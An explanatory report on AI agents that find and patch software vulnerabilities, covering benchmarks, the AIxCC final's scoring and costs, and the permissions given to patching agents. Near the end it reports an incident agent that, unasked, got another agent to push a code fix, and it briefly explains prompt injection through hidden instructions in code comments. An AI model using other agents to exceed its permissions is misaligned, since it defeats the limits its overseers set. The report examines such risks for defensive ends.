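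The agents also tended to patch where the program crashed. In 92 of the SEC-bench tasks, the developers fixed the bug outside the functions listed in the crash report. Codex still changed one of the listed functions in 64% of its patches for those tasks.

### PatchBench

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In every task, the real fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. The PatchBench team moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorised fix would no longer work. The share of memorised patches then fell almost to zero by the team's similarity measure. The team also prepared a correct reference patch for every task by hand.

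A task counts as solved only if the patch prevents crashes on all the crashing inputs the team's fuzzers found. The patched program must also handle harmless inputs without new sanitizer errors, produce the same output as the program with the reference patch, and pass the same project tests.

The team tested 11 agents. The last column in the table follows from the two before it, because a patch must stop the original PoV to count as solved.

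| Agent and model | Stopped the original PoV | Solved | Wrong, among patches that stopped the PoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 39% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Team Atlanta's system, both models | 92.0% | 48.4% | 47% |
| Trail of Bits' Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 42.7% | 41% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 56% |
| Theori's RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% | 36% |

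RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks, but its patches that stopped the PoV were wrong no more often than Codex's. Its main weakness was that it often produced no working patch, though for a maintainer no patch can be better than a wrong one. RoboDuck ends a run if it fails to apply a patch and lets the model give up when it is not confident, so it may have finished mostly the easier tasks.

The contest systems solved fewer tasks than the best general-purpose agents, even when both used the same models. The Maryland team thinks some of the contest systems' fixed procedures, which compensated for weaker models in 2025, now limit performance. For example, one of Team Atlanta's agents can change only one function per patch.

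The error rates in the last column are close to those Zhang and colleagues found with a much older model. PatchBench left out the flaws that an agent can fix right where the program crashed, so the similar rates don't show that models have stopped improving. Comparing models within the benchmark is fairer. With the open-source agent OpenHands, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of the tasks and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%. The share of original PoVs that their patches stopped rose only from 96.2% to 98.1%, so a benchmark that only reran the PoV would have missed most of the improvement.

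Of Codex's 81 wrong patches, 41 added a local check near the crash but left other routes to the flaw open. A few agents' patches were much cruder. Buttercup stopped one overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the share of tasks Codex solved only from 59.2% to 61.5%, a level it had already reached at $15. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks.

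### How reliable the stricter checks are

The average share of solved tasks would have been 8.1 percentage points higher without the check that compares the program's output on harmless inputs. The team reviewed 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found all 18 were wrong.

A patching service cannot run the same check on a new flaw, because it has no correct version of the program to compare with. It can only compare the patched program with the faulty one, which is a weaker check.

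Even the full set of checks misses some mistakes. The team reviewed the accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1% of Codex's patches left part of the cause in place. Excluding those patches would lower Codex's score from 59% to about 55%.

Tests can also reject good patches. *CVE-Bench* (2026), another benchmark, found that five of its security tests had rejected valid fixes that differed from the expected ones. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points.

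### The FLAWED study

The lowest success rate comes from a study published in August 2026 by 1Password, which sells security software. Mierczuk and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six recent flaws in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim and three other programs. They called the results FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".

The models worked in three ways: writing a patch in a single attempt, revising it with the help of a validator, or exploring freely. For each flaw, the researchers wrote nine prompts that varied in style, completeness and accuracy. Some gave the wrong cause or recommended the wrong fix. Twenty attempts at each combination produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the published fix.

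A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing anything else the program did. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the main results, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the failures:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
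|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else wrongly | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Did not fully fix the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Did not fully fix the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

About 4.5% of patches introduced new security flaws. In PatchBench, about 4% of results failed the check for new sanitizer errors on harmless inputs, which is a narrower kind of mistake. Incomplete fixes and unwanted changes in behaviour were much more common in both studies.

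The success rate was 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the fix, and still only 31% when all of its guidance was correct.

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows of the table were also fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, the flaw let a user's input reach a component that could run it as code. Both models often wrote a fragile patch that neutralised certain characters in the input, which stops the known attack but might not stop one written differently. The sound fix was to replace the component with a restricted one.

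### How far to trust the 26%

The researchers chose hard cases. The official fix for each flaw had to involve several files, functions or paths through the code, and the six flaws had an average severity of about 9.1 out of 10. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet, one of the researchers, said they wanted flaws serious enough that defenders would urgently turn to a model for help, and recent enough that the models could not have memorised the fixes. These are good reasons, but choosing such flaws means that the 26% does not apply to flaws in general.

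The same two models also did most of the grading. Each patch was graded by the model that wrote it and by the other, and the researchers averaged the two grades. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed, but two models can easily miss the same mistake. Both companies have since released stronger models.

Trail of Bits published a rebuttal in September. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises its main objections: some prompts specified the wrong fix or prohibited running tests, and the models used their default reasoning settings instead of the highest available. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task, but it acknowledges that this is far too generous a measure of complete repair.

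The wrong guidance explains only a little of the result, because correct guidance raised the success rate by just five points. The limits on testing and reasoning could matter more. 1Password acknowledged in an October update that its constraints may have held the agents back.

Both sides have something at stake. 1Password may benefit from warnings about insecure AI-written code. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and the FLAWED paper used two patches from that project as a case study in failure. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) says that all the FLAWED paper's authors came to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier work such as AutoPatchBench. 1Password has released all the patches and its grading software, so other researchers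 can check the results.

### Evidence in favour of the patches

Many flaws are much easier to fix than these six. Wheeler writes that a fix often changes only one line or a few neighbouring ones, and that AI can be especially good at such fixes once it knows what is wrong. The AIxCC results support this, as the two simple agents between them correctly patched 36 of the 63 flaws, mostly textbook cases such as a missing length check or an unsafe setting. In SEC-bench, too, the developers' fix lay outside the functions in the crash report for only 92 of the 300 flaws.

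Real projects also provide some evidence. PatchIsland's pdfbox patch nearly matched the fix that the maintainers merged. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that its engineers, working with OpenAI's models, proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects in the first week. That figure doesn't show how many changes the maintainers accepted, or separate the models' work from the engineers'.

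The studies also lack a good comparison with human programmers, who make mistakes in security fixes too. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile review of the FLAWED paper, points out that the paper describes two faulty human fixes. Linux's maintainers released a fix with an off-by-one error, and the maintainers of the web server freenginx wrote one that let a client crash the server. Two examples are far too few to estimate a human error rate, but the Maryland team also found faulty human fixes while building PatchBench. It had to discard tasks because the developers' official fix did not address the cause of the flaw.

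## Budgets, scoring and failures in the AI Cyber Challenge final

The AIxCC final is still the main public test of whether these systems can work unattended. Seven of them ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, and their builders could not correct or restart them. Companies have run larger scans since but have published much less about their failures.

### Running without people

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the conditions for the final. Each team installed its system on rented machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and lost access to the machines when the scored round opened on 26 June 2025. During the round, a system could reach only the contest's server, the approved language models and whatever it needed to build the challenge code. Teams learned in advance roughly how many challenges to expect, but not which projects they would come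 from.

Each system had to ration a budget of $85,000 for machines and $50,000 for language models. Nothing it submitted after exhausting either budget would count, so a system that spent too fast in the first two days could have scored nothing in the other four. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, often with several running at once.

The budgets were much larger than in the 2024 semifinal. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) gives the semifinal limits as four hours and $100 of model calls per challenge. In the final, $50,000 over 53 challenges averaged about $940 each. The teams had three unscored practice rounds between April and June 2025.

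### How submissions earned points

A system could earn up to two points for a PoV, six for a patch and one for correctly judging a static-analysis alert. It could also submit a "bundle", a statement that a PoV, a patch and an alert, or any two of them, concerned the same flaw. A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch earned half their combined value, and linking an alert to both added three points. An incorrect bundle lost points.

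Everything except the bundle lost value directly with time. The organisers multiplied its full value by a time factor:

τ = 0.5 + remaining time / (2 × total time)

The factor τ falls linearly from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. Suppose a system submits a patch three hours into a 12-hour full scan. Nine hours remain, so τ is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875, and the patch earns 6 × 0.875 = 5.25 points. A PoV submitted after one hour would earn another 1.92 points, and bundling the two would add 3.58, for a total of 10.75.

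The organisers then multiplied the whole challenge score by an accuracy multiplier:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the system's counted submissions in that challenge that were accurate. If half were accurate, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, so the system keeps almost 94% of its points. The penalty grows quickly below that:

| Accurate submissions | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 |
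| 50% | 0.9375 |
| 40% | 0.8704 |
| 25% | 0.6836 |
| 10% | 0.3439 |

### What the rules rewarded

A patch submitted at the last minute earned three points, more than the fastest possible PoV, so it made sense to keep working on a difficult patch until the deadline. It also made sense to submit a PoV, a patch and a bundle for each flaw, since together they could earn 12 points.

Occasional mistakes reduce the score very little. Suppose a system's only submission in a challenge is a PoV worth 1.92 points, and it has a doubtful patch ready at the three-hour mark. A correct patch would add 5.25 points, while a wrong one would halve the system's accuracy and lose 0.12 points. The patch is therefore worth submitting even if it has only a one-in-forty chance of being right.

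Repeated mistakes carried a much larger penalty. A system that had earned 40 points in a challenge from eight accurate submissions would lose almost nothing for one wrong patch, but more than 10 points for 20 wrong patches.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted to discourage spam while leaving room for experiments. That is reasonable in a contest, but a maintainer loses time reviewing even the first wrong patch.

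Duplicate patches lowered a system's accuracy, but duplicate PoVs did not. Neither did patches that built but failed the project's tests, because a system might not have been given those tests. To count as correct, a patch had to stop every PoV that the organisers or any of the seven teams had produced for the flaw. This was a stricter check than a system could run with only its own PoVs.

The rule on duplicate patches caused trouble for 42-b3yond-6ug. In *Two-year Recap*, team member lkmidas (2025) recalls that the final ruling came after the last practice round. Very close to the deadline, the team wrote two new components to remove duplicates and had little chance to test them.

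### The ranking and Theori's penalty

Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gives each team's overall accuracy. The scores and penalties in this table come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Final score | Accurate submissions | Points lost to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 0.6 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 16.3 |
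| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | 1.1 |

Before penalties, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori lost 16.3 points to the multiplier, which dropped it to third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Second place paid $3 million and third place paid $1.5 million.

Most of Theori's penalty came from the wrong patches described earlier, which its system submitted in bursts. But the multiplier applies to everything in a challenge, so it also reduced the system's points for correct PoVs. Comparing Carney's figures, which leave out the penalty, with those of Zhang and colleagues, which include it, shows that Theori lost nearly nine points on patches and almost four each on PoVs and bundles.

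Theori lost fewer points because the multiplier was applied separately to each challenge. It lost 7.2% of its points, whereas a single multiplier based on its 44% accuracy across the whole final would have removed about 9.5%.

### Systems that stopped

Trail of Bits' system stopped sending activity logs after the third of the seven phases, and Theori's after the fourth. Neither system's score rose after that. Lacrosse's system used up its resources on duplicate proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) and crashed. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring in all seven phases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it built most of its lead after the second phase, as its closest rivals failed.

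Reliability probably explains the size of Team Atlanta's lead better than it explains who won. Only nine of the 63 planted flaws came after the third phase. Even if Trail of Bits' system had instantly found, patched and bundled all nine and judged every alert correctly, it would have gained about 123 points, and Team Atlanta was 173 ahead. Second place was much closer, and one more well-handled flaw could have secured it for either Trail of Bits or Theori.

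Smaller failures also affected the scores. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for PoVs, 70.1 points, but earned only 14.2 for patches because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted them. The team had made stability its first principle after its semifinal system failed completely on one or two challenges. Shellphish's system had 53 components, and Zhang and colleagues think its complexity made it less reliable.

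Several of these problems appear only when a system runs for a long time or at large scale, so an hour-long test might have missed them. In the first practice round, 42-b3yond-6ug's main fuzzers stopped halfway because they had saved so many inputs that compressing them took too long. Its triage component also fell behind on incoming crashes. In the second round, the team hit limits on how often it could call the models, and the software that passed jobs between components crashed under the load.

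### How Team Atlanta stayed up, and nearly didn't

Team Atlanta's *Atlantis Infrastructure* describes how the team tried to contain failures. Each new challenge got its own manager program on a separate machine. The manager allocated part of both budgets to the challenge and gave each component a language-model key with its own spending limit. A crash or overspending on one challenge therefore could not stop work on the others. Two search modules also worked on every challenge, in case one failed.

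The team prepared more than 50 test projects and ran its system through seven full rehearsals, four of its own and the three official ones, but missed a serious bug until a final check against the organisers' server. To stop the patching agents from editing harnesses, the team had blocked changes to any file with "fuzz" in its path. Every challenge sat in a folder whose name began with "ossfuzz", so the system could not patch anything.

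Team Atlanta found the cause a few hours before the deadline and fixed it within an hour. Without patches, the team would have placed sixth with about 86 points, nearly all from PoVs (79.6) and judging alerts (6.0).

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Their plain fuzzer and simple patching agents each handled just over half of the planted flaws, but they were given the right harnesses and PoVs. Applying these techniques reliably without that help would take a great deal of engineering.

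Trail of Bits had to leave its failed system silent for several phases of the contest, whereas an engineer at a commercial service can restart a failed system once someone notices the problem. A maintainer can receive no reports either because the scanner has crashed or because it has found nothing, so a continuous service needs a way to report that it is still working.

### How many flaws there were

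Published accounts give different totals for both planted and real flaws. When DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025, Carney's slides listed 70 planted flaws, of which the systems had found 54 and patched 43. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the 70 to 63 in an editor's note. The numbers found and patched did not change, so the share found rose from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%.

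The systems patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws (68%), or about 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA's corrected article incorrectly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found.

There are three figures for real, previously unknown flaws:

- DARPA announced 18, six in C and 12 in Java, while it was still reporting them to maintainers. One of the six was a flaw that maintainers had found and fixed in parallel.
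- Zhang and colleagues, who had the full contest database, count 25 distinct flaws in 10 projects, 10 in C and 15 in Java.
- Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives 27 issues that the security company Ada Logics reproduced after the contest.

The first figure was probably an early count, though none of the three accounts explains the difference between 25 and 27. Woeste calls the 27 "candidate" issues, and several turned out not to be security flaws that needed reporting. Other changes to the code had removed some, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one. Others were outside a project's security policy. The maintainers of poi, for instance, warn users to expect any kind of error when the library processes a document.

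Of the three numbers, 25 is the best count of distinct discoveries. The contest counted any reproducible crash that an input could cause through a harness, so the 25 include memory leaks and programs that ran out of memory, and may not all be serious vulnerabilities.

### What the systems spent

Together the seven systems spent $359,000 of the $945,000 available to them. Language models accounted for $82,000 of that spending. Zhang and colleagues break the spending down by team, and their figures add up to slightly less than DARPA's totals. The last column divides each team's spending by its final score.

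| Team | Machines | Share of machine budget | Models | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | 87% | $29,400 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | 22% | $21,100 | $181 |
| Theori | $20,300 | 24% | $11,500 | $151 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | 74% | $12,200 | $491 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | 65% | $2,900 | $425 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | 46% | $1,100 | $379 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | 8% | $600 | about $810 |

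More than three-quarters of the teams' spending in the final went to compute rather than model calls. The clearest example is 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied on fuzzing and came second for proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) with only $1,100 of model calls. A service that has a frontier model read all the code would have very different costs.

Trail of Bits presents its cost of $181 per point as evidence that good results don't require huge infrastructure. Fuzzing Brain's results give this some support, since it spent almost twice as much in total and scored less. However, the figures for Trail of Bits and Theori leave out the later phases, when their systems were inactive. Those phases included six Wireshark challenges, which were slow to build and used a lot of disk space, so both teams' cost per point might have been higher if their systems had kept running.

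Unspent money isn't always a sign of efficiency either. Lacrosse used 8% of its machine budget because its system crashed.

### The $152 figure

DARPA's most quoted figure is the roughly $152 that the systems spent per task. Carney's slides define a task as one successful PoV, patch, alert judgement or bundle. DARPA's article compares the $152 with bug bounties, which companies pay people for reporting flaws and which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. In an interview published by DARPA, Kathleen Fisher called the amount "super cheap" compared with a person's time.

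The total spending does not fit that definition. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. The submission counts and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues' paper imply only about 430:

| Type of success | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| PoVs | 200 |
| Patches | 100 |
| Alert judgements | 36 |
| Bundles | 91 |

DARPA's $152 figure most likely covers model fees and leaves out the cost of the machines. With 430 successes, the full cost is about $835 each, while model spending alone is $191 each, which is much closer to DARPA's figure. DARPA would have needed about 540 successes to get $152 from the $82,000 spent on models. It may have included duplicate PoVs, which Zhang and colleagues exclude, but it has not published the calculation.

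The $835 is a cost per success, not per flaw. One team could get three successes from a single flaw by submitting a PoV, a patch and a bundle, and all seven teams could score on the same flaw, whereas a bug bounty normally pays once per flaw.

A more useful measure is a team's total spending divided by its accepted patches, which was about $3,300 for Team Atlanta, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $1,600 for Theori. These figures include the cost of searching and of failed attempts, and could still compare well with the cost of paying an expert. However, they exclude the cost of having people check the results afterwards and the cost of building the systems. DARPA had given each finalist $2 million for a year of development.

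### Who can pay outside a contest

Team Atlanta spent an average of about $1,950 on each challenge. At that price, one scan every working day would cost a project nearly $500,000 a year. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system without budget controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

These numbers support Kilian and Ingram's view that most projects cannot afford this on their own. Google has an interest in saying so because it offers OSS-Fuzz with CodeMender as the alternative, but that alternative makes economic sense. Google pays the model bill, which depends mainly on how many crashes the fuzzers find and much less on the size of the codebase or how often it changes.

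Companies with security budgets can buy scans directly. According to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), Anthropic bills Claude Security scans as ordinary model use, so customers pay by the amount of text the model processes. Most open-source projects have no comparable budget and need a donor.

AI companies have become the main donors of model credits. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave AIxCC's finalists $350,000 in credits. In August 2026 Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to a fund for open-source security. The fund's grants can pay for fixing flaws in widely used projects, for automated scanning and patching that other projects can copy, and for redesigns that rule out whole classes of attack.

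Credits cover the use of a model to read code, but not the time maintainers spend reading its reports. TNW makes this point about Anthropic's fund, which it expects to help mainly projects that already have people to do the work. Projects that depend on donated credits also can't be sure the donor will renew them.

### OSS-CRS

The other option is to make the systems cheaper to run. All seven finalists released their code, but more than six months later hardly anyone outside the original teams could use it. Chin and colleagues found that each system depended on the contest's cloud setup, which the organisers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each team had also built its own tools for tracking model spending, testing patches and moving files between components.

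OSS-CRS provides those shared parts in one framework that runs on a single machine. A user chooses a project that already works with OSS-Fuzz, selects one or more search or patching systems, and gives each a fixed number of processor cores, a set amount of memory and a model budget in dollars. All language model calls go through a central program that adds up the cost and rejects further calls from a system that has used its budget. The systems exchange inputs, PoVs and patches through shared folders, so if one crashes, the others can continue.

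Chin and colleagues moved Team Atlanta's three search modules to this framework and tried them on eight open-source projects. Each project got at most $50 of model calls and 24 hours on 16 processor cores. Those 384 core-hours are about 2% of the 18,000 that Team Atlanta had planned for one full scan in the contest.

The trial found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one and not yet responded to the other six reports. The model budget for all eight projects was $400, so model fees were at most $40 per bug, excluding the cost of the machine and the people who reviewed every patch before sending it.

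This is good evidence that a useful search can cost far less than the contest systems did. It doesn't show how much the language models contributed, because Chin and colleagues do not report what ordinary fuzzing would have found in the same projects with the same machine time. The cheaper setup also left out some of the original system's fuzzing tools. Each project still needs at least one working harness, which someone may have to write.

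Running the trial's search every day would cost up to $18,250 a year in model fees for each project. Many volunteer projects could not afford that, but it is a small amount for a donor. Anthropic's $35 million fund could cover 1,000 projects for almost two years if all of it went on scanning and someone else supplied the machines.

Later results suggest that the trial's success was repeatable. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, with nine fixed and eight more confirmed. Fuzzing Brain's system, now also hosted by the Open Source Security Foundation, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of these vulnerabilities and patched 36. Woeste gives no costs for either effort, so it is unclear whether they were as cheap as the trial.

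## Who may merge a patch and what the agent may touch

However cheaply a system produces a patch, the patch protects nobody until it enters the official code and reaches users. An agent could in principle take it all the way, but it would need seven separate powers:

1. Read the project's code.
2. Run the code, usually as a test build.
3. Send a report about a flaw.
4. Open a change request, which is a proposed change that others can inspect first. GitHub calls this a pull request.
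5. Approve a change request.
6. Merge the change.
7. Release a new version to users.

Mistakes do more damage further down the list. If an agent misreads the picture viewer's caption code, it wastes some compute, and if it then sends a report, it also wastes a maintainer's time. An agent that can merge could add the patch that discards every caption to the official code. If it can also release, users lose their captions. A change request is the last step that people can ignore, and most systems stop there or earlier.

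The last two rows of the table concern agents that companies use on their own code. Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking work, describes a set of agents that fix vulnerabilities. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, describes the agents that write and review Anthropic's code.

| System | Read | Run | Report | Open a change request | Approve | Merge | Release |
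|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIxCC finalists | Yes | Yes | To the scoring server only | To the scoring server only | No | No | No |
| CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a patch after staff review | No | No | No | No |
| OSS Scanner | Yes | Yes | Yes, by email | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Security | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Prepares one | No | No | No |
| MDASH | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
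| Atlassian's agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | After a person approves | Checks the deployment |
| Anthropic's internal agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some code | Some code | Not stated |

Big Sleep searches for flaws and leaves the patching to CodeMender, so it needs only the first three powers.

Some scanners can also hold up other people's changes. According to Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark*, MDASH's findings can stop a build in Azure DevOps, the company's system for building and shipping software. The Codex Security hook can also block a programmer's commit. A false alarm then delays legitimate work but can't put bad code into the program.

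### Checks before sending and before merging

People at the company that runs the agent can review a patch before sending it, and people on the project can review it before merging it.

Google staff and project maintainers both currently check CodeMender's open-source patches, but Google has always described its own review as provisional. *Google Cloud Security launches CodeMender for bug fixes* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes Popa and Flynn as saying that human researchers "currently" review every patch. Google DeepMind (2025) justified the review by saying that mistakes in code security could be costly. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram called the staff review in the OSS-Fuzz pipeline "a temporary measure" for the beta phase. They give no end date and no success rate that the agent would have to reach first. If the staff review ended, only the maintainers would check the patches.

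Anthropic normally has outside security firms validate findings before it tells maintainers about them, but it skips that step for projects that use its OSS Scanner service. Agents check each other's findings instead, and the reports go straight to the project. Before the service existed, Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed findings at their request. The service's terms state that its patches may be incomplete or break something, and make maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch before they change any code.

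With Claude Security, the customer owns the code and so makes the second check. The service has run its scans on Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, since August 2026. According to Anthropic, the agent writes a patch for each validated finding and puts it on a branch, a separate copy of the code that holds the change for review. A dashboard shows the customer which lines would change. SecurityWeek adds that any fix must go through Claude Code and get a person's approval before deployment. Someone therefore has to decide on each fix, but they may do so without reading the patch carefully.

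Microsoft is less specific about MDASH. MDASH's findings appear as alerts beside the code that engineers are reviewing, and Microsoft writes that each finding follows the same path as any other code change, with an owner and a pull request. It doesn't say whether an agent or an engineer opens the request, or who approves it. Engineers probably approve it, judging by Microsoft's description of the system as support for its security teams.

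Some evidence suggests that people take part in the final stage of OpenAI's Codex Security. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed by June 2026. The figure doesn't show who wrote the fixes or how closely anyone examined them.

The AIxCC systems worked with the least supervision but had no authority over real code. Each sent its patches to the contest's server as diff files, which list the lines to add and remove. Kim and colleagues note that the organisers checked the patches by hand after the contest. Zhang and colleagues report that the systems patched 12 of the 25 real flaws they discovered. Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest, worked with two other organisations to contact the maintainers privately and give them the PoVs and advice on fixing the flaws.

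Zhang and colleagues suggest "full autonomy" as a goal for later contests. They mean that a system would write its own harnesses and handle any build process, not that it would merge its own patches.

### Companies that let agents merge

According to Clinton, Claude writes about 80% of the code that enters Anthropic's codebase, and an internal version of an agent called Claude Tag merges more than half of all code.

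Several agents review each change request, each looking for a narrow type of problem. Their authority depends on the risk. Some codebases always require a person's approval. Elsewhere, agents can approve changes themselves, and Anthropic logs each approval with the reasons for it. People then review a sample of these changes, weighted towards the riskier ones. A new AI reviewer starts by posting comments for a person to approve, and the security team tests it by trying to get malicious changes past it.

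Sampling is better at revealing a repeated mistake than at stopping a single bad change. Clinton doesn't give the size of the sample, but suppose people check one in ten automatic approvals, chosen at random. There is then a 90% chance that nobody checks a given bad merge. If an agent makes the same kind of mistake 20 times, people have about an 88% chance of seeing at least one instance (1 − 0.9²⁰), though by then most of the bad code may already be in use.

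Clinton doesn't separate security patches from other changes, so it is unclear how many security patches merge without a person reading them first. One agent that repairs faults has much less freedom. When an alert reports a problem in a running service, the agent reads the logs, looks for the cause and sometimes writes a fix, but it is not allowed to deploy it.

Clinton also cites Intercom, a customer-service software company that automatically approves 19% of its change requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. This is encouraging, but people presumably still approved the other 81%, so automatic approval is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Downtime is also a poor measure for security patches, because a service with a half-fixed flaw keeps running normally until somebody attacks it.

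Atlassian's agents investigate a flaw, write and test the fix, open the change request and later verify the deployment, but an engineer has to approve the change. The company advises others to keep people in control of verification and to use tests that give the same result every time.

None of these three companies describes a policy of merging security patches without a person.

### Opting in, opting out and bans on AI code

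Anyone may read open-source code, so a company doesn't need a project's permission to scan it. The consent rules mostly govern what the company sends afterwards.

OSS Scanner sends unchecked reports only to projects that ask for them. A maintainer opens a change request in the service's GitHub repository and supplies the project's address, a contact and build instructions. Anthropic then checks by hand that the applicant is a core maintainer. Without this check, a stranger could enroll someone else's project and receive details of unfixed flaws. Nine projects had joined by 10 October 2026, two days after the launch. Curl applied at the end of that month.

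Pogorelec reports that maintainers of enrolled projects can specify what to test, which inputs might come from an attacker, how to rate severity and what kinds of patches would help. Joining doesn't start the usual 90-day countdown to publication, which can start only if Anthropic later validates a finding and tells the maintainers it has done so.

A project can pause the unchecked reports by changing one setting, or opt out by deleting its folder from the repository. A project that opts out goes back to receiving only reports that people have checked, so Anthropic might still scan its code.

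Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This limit protects overstretched volunteers from unchecked findings, but they must wait for Anthropic's slower human review. Even a well-organised project may decide the reports aren't worth the effort. Curl's maintainers accepted five of their first 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and Stenberg writes that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if later findings are as trivial.

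CodeMender, by contrast, sends patches to C and C++ projects that already use OSS-Fuzz unless they opt out in their OSS-Fuzz settings. Google is in effect treating a project's consent to fuzzing as consent to patches written by a model. This imposes little on maintainers, because each patch comes with a bug report they would have received anyway, and they can ignore the patch. Still, some maintainers may not know they can opt out.

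Some projects ban or restrict code written by AI. Kilian and Ingram write that Google checks each project's guidelines and withholds its patches if the guidelines restrict such code. Google could easily miss a rule that maintainers agreed on in a discussion but never added to the guidelines.

Consent is simpler when a company scans its own software. According to Anthropic's help page, an owner of the customer's account turns on Claude Security and, for code on GitHub, chooses which repositories it may read. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as saying that the service scans "code you own", which should rule out using it on a competitor's private code.

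### What the agent can reach

These agents build unfamiliar code and run it on inputs designed to break it, so their operators also have to limit what the agents can access.

Kim and colleagues describe the restricted network of the AIxCC final mainly as a way to keep the contest fair. The restriction also kept the systems away from real projects.

OSS Scanner's scans run without internet access. The project's build instructions install everything the code needs beforehand, so the agent shouldn't have to download anything during the scan. The restriction should keep a test input from reaching anyone else's system and make it harder for details of an unfixed flaw to leak.

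CodeMender's pipeline tests each patch in an isolated environment because the patch is new code from a model, and nobody has yet confirmed that it is safe to run.

An agent can also become dangerous through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will process, such as a comment in a file, and the model may follow them. Anthropic's programmers therefore run their coding agents on remote machines that can connect only to an approved list of destinations. An agent that followed an attacker's instructions would have few places to send stolen data.

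Splitting the work is another way to keep dangerous permissions from the model. AI Engineer's *Giving a Patching Agent Production Access Without Giving It the Keys* (2026) describes PatchPilot, which updates the third-party software that programs depend on. One part of the system reasons about the update, and a separate part carries out the steps that need special access. The tests run inside a microVM, a small virtual machine that limits what an agent under an attacker's control could reach.

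Setting permissions for each agent separately can fail. Anthropic's incident agent could write documents, post in company channels and read logs, but it couldn't change code. After a model upgrade, it used the company's chat system to ask another agent, which could write code, to push a fix, though nobody had told it to. A human review step caught the request. Clinton concludes that an agent's limits must account for the other agents it can contact, and that restricting access is safer than relying on instructions.

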